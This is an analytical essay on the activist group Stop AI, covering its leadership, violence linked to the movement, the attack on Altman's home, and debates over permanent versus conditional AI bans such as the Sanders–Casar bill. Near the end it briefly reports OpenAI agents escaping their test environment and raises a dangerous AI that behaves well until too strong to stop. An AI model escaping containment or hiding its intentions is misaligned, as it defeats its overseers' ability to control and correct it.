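Stop AI's last public event of 2025 was a vigil outside San Francisco City Hall. Members held lanterns and prayed for every human life, including the lives of people who work at AI companies. "We think their lives are sacred and important too," one of them said. This treats nonviolence as a principle, which gives members a reason to reject violence even if they come to think it would work. The group's proposal contains no such principle. Hall's Catholic faith may have influenced the change, though the November statement had also said that the group wished no harm on anyone, including AI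 developers.

Stop AI also stopped relying on a single leader. Levy had described Hall as "interim leader" that November. By February 2026 it had a leadership council that included Kaufmyn, and by April it had five co-leaders. Kaufmyn told Morgan that members of the climate group Extinction Rebellion were mentoring them in what it calls "regenerative culture", which means building healthy relationships through mutual care. She said the aim was to understand what had happened and keep it from happening again.

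The group began to protest more at City Hall and less at AI companies. Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF in June 2026 that she hoped to win over the city's supervisors, especially the board's president, Rafael Mandelman, who had once attended her divorce party. About 20 people came to each of the group's two press conferences that month. Although the new approach changed how members spoke about the danger, they still believed that AI would probably cause human extinction.

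### Was Reichstadter removed too?

On 14 April 2026, Stop AI posted on X that it had removed both founders. That is hard to reconcile with Reichstadter's appearance at its press conference that June. Earlier descriptions of his place in the group also conflict.

| When | Source | How it described Reichstadter |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Stop AI | Co-founder and press contact |
| September 2025 | Futurism | On hunger strike as part of the group |
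| November 2025 | Stop AI | One of three members about to stand trial |
| December 2025 | KQED | A member |
| February 2026 | Morgan | Left in August 2025 amid internal disputes, but kept ties |
| April 2026 | Stop AI, in Goldman | Removed in 2025 |
| June 2026 | Gazetteer SF | "Currently affiliated" with the group |

The most likely explanation is that he stopped being an organiser in August 2025 but remained an ally. He and Kaufmyn still faced charges over the same blockade, so they had good reason to appear in public together, and reporters could easily have mistaken him for a member. Stop AI's November notice is harder to explain, but whoever wrote it may have used "members" loosely for all three defendants. He may also have rejoined by June 2026, though nobody has said so.

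It is unclear whether he left or the group removed him, and his exit from PauseAI the year before is just as unclear. Stop AI had a reason to say it had removed him in its April 2026 account, because somebody had attacked Sam Altman's home four days earlier and reporters were asking about the group's past.

Reichstadter does not seem to have left Stop AI over nonviolence. According to Techdirt, he wrote in September 2024 that if AGI developers were treated with precaution proportional to the danger, "many would have a bullet put through their head". That is hard to reconcile with the group's pledge of nonviolence, but he remained one of its leaders for almost a year afterwards. His known protests since leaving have been peaceful, including the hunger strike and the blockade of Anthropic.

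### The attack on Altman's home

In the early hours of 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, who had allegedly gone on to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break its glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and arson.

He was carrying a document with a section on "our impending extinction", according to the federal complaint. The Wall Street Journal reported this in July, in an article excerpted in Slashdot's *WSJ Reports on 'Hard-line Activists Ramping Up for the War With AI'* (2026). By then he had pleaded not guilty, and his lawyers had said his actions appeared to come from an "acute mental-health crisis, not a desire to harm".

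Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned the attack and said he had never been a member, though he had used both groups' online forums. PauseAI said he had joined its public Discord server two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of them an explicit call to violence. In one, from December 2025, he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." On Stop AI's forum, he introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Somebody told him firmly that it would, and he never posted there again. Stop AI says this was several months before the attack.

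The group enforced its rule, but the rule could only keep talk of violence off the forum. Perhaps somebody should have asked him why he wanted to know, though that is easier to see afterwards. A moderator who reported every such question to the police would report many people who never hurt anyone. The members who reported Kirchner had much more information, because they had lived and worked with him.

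### Does the fear of extinction breed violence?

Weiss-Blatt, who wrote the Techdirt article, argues that almost any sacrifice looks small to people who believe human extinction is close. She told Goldman that young and anxious followers can therefore become radicalised "even without explicit calls for violence". In December 2024 she had asked whether Stop AI was creating "the next Unabomber", a reference to Ted Kaczynski, who killed three people with bombs in a campaign against modern technology. She deserves some credit for giving this warning almost a year before the lockdown at OpenAI.

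Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who studies anti-technology extremism, warned Goldman against lumping together people who want to eradicate technology by violence and those who campaign for regulation or a pause. Stop AI fits neither description well, since it wants to eradicate a technology through peaceful protest and law. Lubrano's comparison with the Luddites applies to it more clearly. He said that the Luddites, English textile workers who fought the introduction of machines in the 19th century, turned to violence after people ignored their concerns. He thinks that ignoring AI's opponents could have the same effect, and that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of campaign groups.

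The campaigners reply that they give angry people something peaceful to do. Sizemore told Goldman that the attack made nonviolent organising "all the more important" for this reason. Elmore said that PauseAI had always prohibited violence and that the suspect had only ever joined its public server. *You can't trust violence*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that predicting violence from the movement makes it more likely. It adds that environmentalism has been a much bigger cause for much longer, and that most "eco-terrorism" has targeted property, not people. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because few environmentalists have expected everyone to die within three years.

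The cases so far cannot settle whether Stop AI's beliefs cause violence. In early 2025 the group had about 20 active members, and one of them, Kirchner, later allegedly committed an assault. Even if those 20 were a random sample of people who share their beliefs, the true rate of assault among such people could be anywhere from about one in 800 to one in four. But they were not a random sample, since critics took an interest in the group's psychology largely because of the alleged assault. To show that the beliefs cause violence, somebody would have to compare people who hold them with similar people who don't, and nobody has done this.

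The cases also differ. Kirchner allegedly hit a fellow activist in a quarrel over money, and that kind of violence also occurs in groups with no views about extinction. In the same month as the attack on Altman's home, an unknown person fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councilman and left a note reading "no data centers". That shooting may have had nothing to do with a fear of extinction.

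*Beyond Misuse*, a paper from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the American military academy, describes a pattern in earlier episodes of violence over technology. People believed that the technology was doing concentrated harm, that official channels offered no redress, and that they could see whom to blame. Stop AI's proposal encouraged all three beliefs, since it called the American government tyrannical for refusing to protect people from AI and named the companies it held responsible. But many peaceful movements hold similar beliefs, so the pattern is better at explaining an attack afterwards than at predicting one.

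### "Never", or "soon"?

The belief that extinction is near is a likelier cause of violence than the demand for a permanent ban. Kirchner had said since at least February 2024 that nobody should ever build AGI. By Hall's account, Kirchner gave up on nonviolence because the movement was too slow, and slowness only matters to someone who thinks time is short. Friends also said he often talked about the possibility of AI killing his sister. Hall and Kaufmyn wanted a permanent ban as much as he did, so the quarrel in November was not about permanence.

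The little that is known about the Altman suspect supports the same conclusion. He wrote about midnight and impending extinction, and he spent far longer on the forum of PauseAI, which wants a conditional ban, than on Stop AI's. This is weak evidence, because people join forums for many reasons and PauseAI's is much bigger.

Believing that extinction is imminent is clearly not enough by itself to make someone abandon nonviolence. Kaufmyn thought that extinction might be only one to three years away, and she responded by going to jail peacefully. Reichstadter said that the days left to act were "dwindling rapidly" and sat down outside OpenAI again. If Hall's account is right, Kirchner, unlike them, had lost faith in peaceful methods. A group that defends nonviolence only by its success rate would struggle to restore that faith.

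The demand for a permanent ban may have made that loss of faith more likely, because it left Stop AI with few partial victories to celebrate. Hall told KALW that it could be "very scary and very depressing" not to see progress. But PauseAI's goal of a global halt is also a long way off, and a group seeking a permanent ban can still set smaller targets, as Stop AI did when it began to lobby the city's supervisors.

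The fear would not disappear if campaigners kept quiet, because AI companies spread it too. Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026) notes that technology executives have spent years telling the public that their products might lead to human extinction. If the danger is real, people also have a right to hear about it, even if a few react badly.

Activists can warn of extinction without giving a date or calling engineers murderers. After Kirchner disappeared, even Ellen, who had defended the group's 99% figure, asked other activists to stop saying that "AGI may kill us all by 2027".

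## Does demanding "never" cut Stop AI off from other campaigns?

Stop AI has probably lost fewer allies over its demand for a permanent ban than over its tactics and predictions. People who have explained why they keep their distance from the group have mostly cited lawbreaking, violence or exaggerated claims. Several campaigners who want only a pause have still worked with its members. The signs that "never" puts people off are clearer in Congress, where two lawmakers proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence in September 2026.

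### What would end each ban?

Stop AI would not accept any evidence as a reason to lift the ban it demands. In its November 2025 statement, reproduced in the online post *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, the group called for a "permanent global ban on artificial superintelligence".

PauseAI would lift its ban once people knew how to build provably safe AI and had it under democratic control. According to PauseAI's *FAQ*, almost all existing AI would stay legal, and most people in the group consider themselves techno-optimists. Many of them hope that AI will one day do a lot of good, so they have a reason to want a ban that can end. Stop AI would destroy every model as good as GPT-4, so the two groups disagree about today's products as well as the distant future.

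The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement required "strong public buy-in" as well as scientific consensus on safety for lifting the prohibition (Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). If scientists agreed that a system was safe but most people did not want it, the prohibition would stay. The signatories did not specify how much support would be enough or who would measure it. One of them, Stuart Russell, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a requirement for adequate safety measures.

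In 2024 ControlAI, a London campaign group, proposed measures meant to stop anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years, rather than permanently, so that governments could build international institutions and scientists could learn how to control AI. Stop the AI Race organised the march on three companies' San Francisco offices in March 2026. It asked Amodei to commit publicly to pausing Anthropic's AI development, according to Futurism, and made similar demands of OpenAI and xAI.

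The September 2026 bill's sponsors promised to "permanently ban" superintelligence and "temporarily pause" work on advanced AI (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

| Who | What they want to stop | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop AI | AGI and superintelligence | Nothing |
| PauseAI | General-purpose AI more powerful than today's | Knowing how to build provably safe AI, and having it under democratic control |
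| October 2025 statement | Superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety, and strong public buy-in |
| ControlAI (2024) | Superintelligence | 20 years, to prepare institutions and the science of control |
| Stop the AI Race | AI development at Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI | Press reports mention no condition |
| The bill's ban | Superintelligence, and AI with traits that could lead to it | Nothing, unless Congress changes the law |
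| The bill's pause | Models trained on 10²⁵ operations or more | A fully staffed federal department that has set safety rules |

### A permanent ban in Congress

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill's pause on AI would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). Companies would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit their plans before development and get approval before releasing a system publicly (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

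The ban on superintelligence has no such end. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists no evidence that would lift it. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

But any later Congress could repeal even a "permanent" ban. In practice, the bill differs from a conditional ban in who would have to act if the evidence changed. Under a conditional ban, an official body would have to judge whether developers had met the condition. Under this bill, anyone who thought they could build a safe superintelligence would have to persuade Congress to reopen the question. Congress could seek advice from the new department's board of AI experts. The sponsors' summary does not require those experts to believe that control is impossible, a requirement Stop AI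 wants for the agency it proposes.

The bill is also closer to Stop AI's ban on AGI than its name suggests. In their 3 September summary, the sponsors counted AI as superintelligent if it could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which is roughly how most people define AGI. News reports on the bill as introduced describe a system that exceeds human ability, and Stan says the system must beat people in most domains or tasks. Even Stan's version is easier to meet than Stop AI's definition of AGI, which requires a system to outdo any one person in every domain.

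The bill would also ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of six traits that could lead to superintelligence. The first is the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Others include the ability to deceive people, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to modify its own functions. Reason argues that the bill would outlaw the leading companies' current AI, because the sponsors had said that today's models can automate research and hack into computers.

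If that reading is right, the most capable models would still be illegal after the department finished its rules and the pause ended, unless developers removed the listed traits. The sponsors expect the department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Casar also told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. So the bill would probably allow much more AI than Stop AI's proposal would, even though its central ban is just as permanent.

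Nothing suggests that Stop AI's protests led to the bill. When Sanders and Casar announced it, they cited the OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environment in July 2026 and company leaders' admissions that they did not fully understand the technology.

### Who has worked with Stop AI, and who has refused?

PauseAI first broke with Stop AI's founders in 2024 over civil disobedience. The second break, over violence, came after Kirchner allegedly assaulted Hall and disappeared in November 2025. PauseAI specifically disavowed Kirchner, and many others in the AI safety movement disavowed violence, according to an article in *The Atlantic* excerpted in *Some key events described in the Atlantic article*.

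Stop AI and its critics in the movement both took the threat from Kirchner seriously and acted on it the same day. Stop AI's members called AI companies' security teams to warn them about him, and so did whoever wrote *You can't trust violence*.

John Sherman, the podcaster who made the documentary about the San Francisco activists, lost a job over violent talk. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, hired him in 2025 as its director of public engagement. It soon parted ways with him after it came out that he had once called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the risks, Transformer reports. The center did not object to talk of extinction, which it had helped make respectable with its 2023 statement on extinction risk.

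Campaigners who want different things have still protested together. Nearly 200 people joined the march in March 2026, including Reichstadter and members of PauseAI and QuitGPT. Futurism does not name Stop AI as a participant, and it is unclear whether Reichstadter still belonged to the group. But he had co-founded Stop AI, which demanded a permanent ban, and he marched for a pause alongside members of PauseAI, whose American leader says she threw him out. The march did not involve breaking the law, which probably made his presence easier for PauseAI's members to accept. They may have come as individuals, so this is weaker evidence of cooperation than a formal partnership would be.

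David Krueger's appearance at Stop AI's press conference on 1 June 2026 is better evidence of a working relationship. Sizemore, Stop AI's press coordinator, described Krueger's nonprofit, Evitable, as loosely affiliated with the group. According to Gazetteer SF, Krueger urged people to take direct, nonviolent action immediately. He and Stop AI seem to have come together over tactics and urgency. The group's lawbreaking, which had driven PauseAI away, was part of the attraction for Krueger, or at least did not deter him, since the press conference was about a member on trial for blocking a door.

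Stuart Russell also helped by testifying in Kaufmyn's defence, a few months after signing a statement that he insisted was not a ban. An expert witness does not have to agree with the defendant's politics, and Russell presumably testified about the danger from AI rather than how long a ban should last. But he could describe that danger the same way whichever kind of ban he preferred.

Stop AI seems to be linked to other movements mainly through individual members. Kaufmyn and Reichstadter had both protested for other causes before Stop AI, and the group's mentors came from Extinction Rebellion.

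Stop AI also has something to offer artists and trade unions, because its proposal would ban AI-generated images and let each profession vote on AI tools. An illustrator who has lost work to an image generator would get much more from this than from PauseAI's proposal, which would leave nearly all of today's AI legal. But the illustrator would benefit from the proposal's breadth rather than its permanence, since a ten-year ban on generated images, followed by a review, would protect the same jobs for those ten years.

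### Does "never" put people off?

Even supporters of the first blockades objected to the 99% figure in Stop AI's October 2024 press release. One reader, Joseph Miller, wanted the group to drop it so that allies in PauseAI would not have to distance themselves. The figure was higher than any of the estimates PauseAI cites from AI safety researchers, which range from 2% to 97% and average 30%.

Another reader admired the activists' courage but thought the press release was badly written, with too many exclamation marks, and warned that a personal accusation against Altman could get the group sued for libel. They also found it weak to argue that Stop AI must be right because nobody could prove otherwise. This last criticism is closer to an objection to "never", since Stop AI justifies the permanent ban by the lack of proof. Miller's objection is easier to meet, because Stop AI could drop the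 99% figure and still ask for a permanent ban, and it often uses 19% instead.

Demanding "never" will probably also attract fewer people than demanding a ban until superintelligence is safe. People who want a permanent ban can honestly sign a call for the conditional one, since both would stop the work now, but people who hope for a safe superintelligence one day can't honestly sign a call for a permanent ban.

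The October 2025 statement benefited from this, because people with different views could sign it. Yoshua Bengio signed and wrote about what scientists must learn "to safely advance toward superintelligence". Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, also signed, though he called creating such machines immoral and "completely unnecessary". The actor Stephen Fry, another signatory, thought superintelligence would "by definition" be beyond human understanding and control, which is close to Stop AI's own view. If the organisers had asked for a permanent ban, they would presumably have kept Moore and Fry but lost Bengio.

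The Sanders–Casar bill shows more directly how demanding a permanent ban can lose support. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, thinks a pause lasting years might be necessary and has long wanted a federal AI agency. Yet he came out against the bill on the day its sponsors announced it. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) objected to "a permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI", which he thought would leave the United States behind.

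Marcus preferred Anthony Aguirre's wording, which would let developers build more capable systems only once they could show an independent authority, "with high assurance", that they had enough alignment, control and oversight. He liked this because it would give companies a demanding standard to meet and therefore a reason to do the research. Under a permanent ban, a company would gain very little from discovering how to control AGI. Stop AI would reply that the standard would also give companies a reason to exaggerate their results. That is a fair worry, but a strict and well-funded authority could reduce the risk.

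Permanence was only one of Marcus's complaints. He also thought the bill relied naively on benchmarks and paid too little attention to the harms AI already causes. He might have opposed an equally broad conditional ban, though his praise for Aguirre's wording suggests that an end condition mattered to him.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said that Sanders and Casar deserved credit but that "a more measured approach is necessary", according to Roll Call. He did not say whether he objected to the permanence, the prison sentences or something else. Seven weeks later his organisation joined the lawsuit to stop the leading AI companies, so it is very unlikely to have opposed stopping them in principle.

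Casar, one of the two sponsors of a permanent ban, later sought Republican votes for a narrower one. In November 2026 he called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement and said that Republicans might support it. In the interview that Reason cites, he said it would apply "until we have better control on the situation". The narrower scope may have been a more important concession than the end condition, because a company could comply with the bill and still sell chatbots.

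The October 2025 statement shows how broad a coalition behind a conditional demand can be. Its signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser. Bannon and Sanders are also aligned in opposing data centres, as Axios notes. But both of the bill's sponsors are progressives, and ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Signing a statement is also a much smaller commitment than voting for prison sentences, so permanence can explain only part of the difference in support.

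Some people have backed the permanent ban without sharing Stop AI's reasons. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, supported the bill because superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought a ban would be good "for the foreseeable future". Neither remark implies that superintelligence could never be safe. People often support a law that goes further than they would like because it is the one on offer. Only a handful of AI company employees have backed the ban, but they are among the least likely supporters, and their support suggests that "never" is less of a barrier than it would be if people signed only what they fully agreed with.

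A poll could show how many supporters Stop AI would lose by demanding "never", but only if it offered permanent and conditional bans as separate answers. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. People who wanted a permanent ban could have agreed with that too, so the figure doesn't show how many would support only a conditional one. The same poll found that 5% supported the current, largely unregulated approach. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure presumably includes people with no opinion, and it doesn't show how long the rest would want a ban to last.

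### The case for a plain "no"

Stop AI can answer that it is too early to argue about what would justify lifting a ban, because both kinds of campaigner want governments to stop companies from building more powerful AI now. Both would need much the same treaty, inspectors and chip tracking. They would have to settle their disagreement only if somebody claimed to have met the condition for lifting the ban, which might take decades or never happen.

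This is largely true of the most advanced models, but the two sides would disagree on some points from the first day. PauseAI would keep nearly all current AI, while Stop AI would destroy much of it. People who want the ban to end one day also have a reason to fund safety research in the meantime, which Stop AI thinks is futile. A coalition could postpone both disputes during a campaign, but it would have to resolve them before anyone could write the law.

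The demand for a permanent ban may also attract people whose main objection to AGI is not about safety. A translator who has lost her job to AI would not get it back through proof that AGI was harmless, and "not until it is safe" can sound to her like a promise that companies may go ahead once the engineers are satisfied. Kirchner's early worry that people would lose their sense of purpose was also not mainly about safety. Others might fear that even a perfectly obedient AGI would give its owners too much power for democracy to survive.

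Conditional campaigners have partly answered this. The public could refuse its buy-in for any reason, including jobs, and PauseAI asks for democratic control as well as proof of safety. Hardin lists lost livelihoods, freedoms and dignity alongside extinction when publicising the October 2025 statement. But a majority could still consent, and the translator could be in the minority. No condition would satisfy someone who thinks AGI would be wrong even if most voters wanted it, so only a permanent ban reflects that view.

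Stop AI has not made the most of this advantage. It has not yet used its newer concerns about jobs and surveillance to explain why the ban should be permanent. Its case for "never" still rests on the lack of proof, which gives a translator or a teacher no particular reason to prefer Stop AI to PauseAI.

### Would a weaker ban get in the way?

Radical movements often worry that small improvements will reduce support for a bigger change. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, compare campaigners for an AI ban with socialists who wondered whether to oppose social democratic reforms in case these pacified the working class. They also mention animal abolitionists, who fear that better conditions on farms will make a practice they want to end seem acceptable. An AI abolitionist could fear that visible safety tests and modest regulations would reassure the public while companies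 kept working towards AGI.

Their paper responds to three other philosophers, Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, who argue that preventing AI accidents might make extinction more likely. The three reason that people are unlikely to support a ban until they see AI do serious harm, so a campaign might do better to let accidents happen and then use them to build support. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that this is morally permissible or that it would work. Companies could dismiss a small accident as a glitch, a big one might come too late, and a dangerous AI might behave well until it was too strong to stop.

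They would use anger over lost jobs instead. Unemployment is harder to dismiss, affects far more people, and could bring in trade unions that already know how to organise across borders. But the losses would have to come quickly, because if AI replaced people gradually, governments could calm each group with small concessions, and workers might blame themselves for failing to retrain. The two authors therefore suggest that in the short run campaigners might support faster automation and oppose policies that soften it, such as labour protections or a basic income.

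This would be a bad strategy for Stop AI, which expects that AGI could kill everyone within years and so has good reason not to speed AI up. In reply to a similar objection, the two authors argue that investors need profitable products, so mass automation would probably come before the most dangerous systems. But a company could also develop those systems with models that it used only for its own research. The authors also accept that mass unemployment might bring authoritarian governments to power or raise the risk of war, and that workers would have little reason to trust a movement that had done nothing to save their jobs.

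The paper also argues that reform weakens a movement, but it does not measure this. The events of 2026 fit one part of the argument, because the escape of OpenAI's agents gave Sanders and Casar a reason to propose their ban. But the accident helped campaigners without their having to allow it, and the bill combines reform with abolition. The department that would write the safety rules would also enforce the permanent ban, so in this case the reform would build something abolitionists need.

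Sterri and Skjelbred count temporary moratoria as bans, and they think reliably safe AI would ultimately be much better than a blanket ban on research, so they do not want a permanent ban for its own sake. Their worry about reform therefore applies much less to a conditional ban than to measures that let AGI development continue. A hen in a bigger cage is still on a farm, but a pause that worked would stop AGI development and give Stop AI most of what it wants on AGI for as long as it lasted.

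An abolitionist who accepts a conditional ban risks somebody declaring the condition met. The history of whaling suggests that such a ban can last even when there is a good case for lifting it. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to pause commercial whaling and to review the decision by 1990. Its scientists later found that some populations could support limited hunting, but by then many member countries opposed whaling on principle, so the pause is still in force and has become close to a permanent ban.

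Japan, which had wanted the commission to allow sustainable hunting, left in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling. If a powerful country left an AI treaty because the others kept changing the conditions, it could then build an AGI. Campaigners who privately want "never" would risk this if they signed up to "not until" and then refused to accept any evidence that the conditions had been met.
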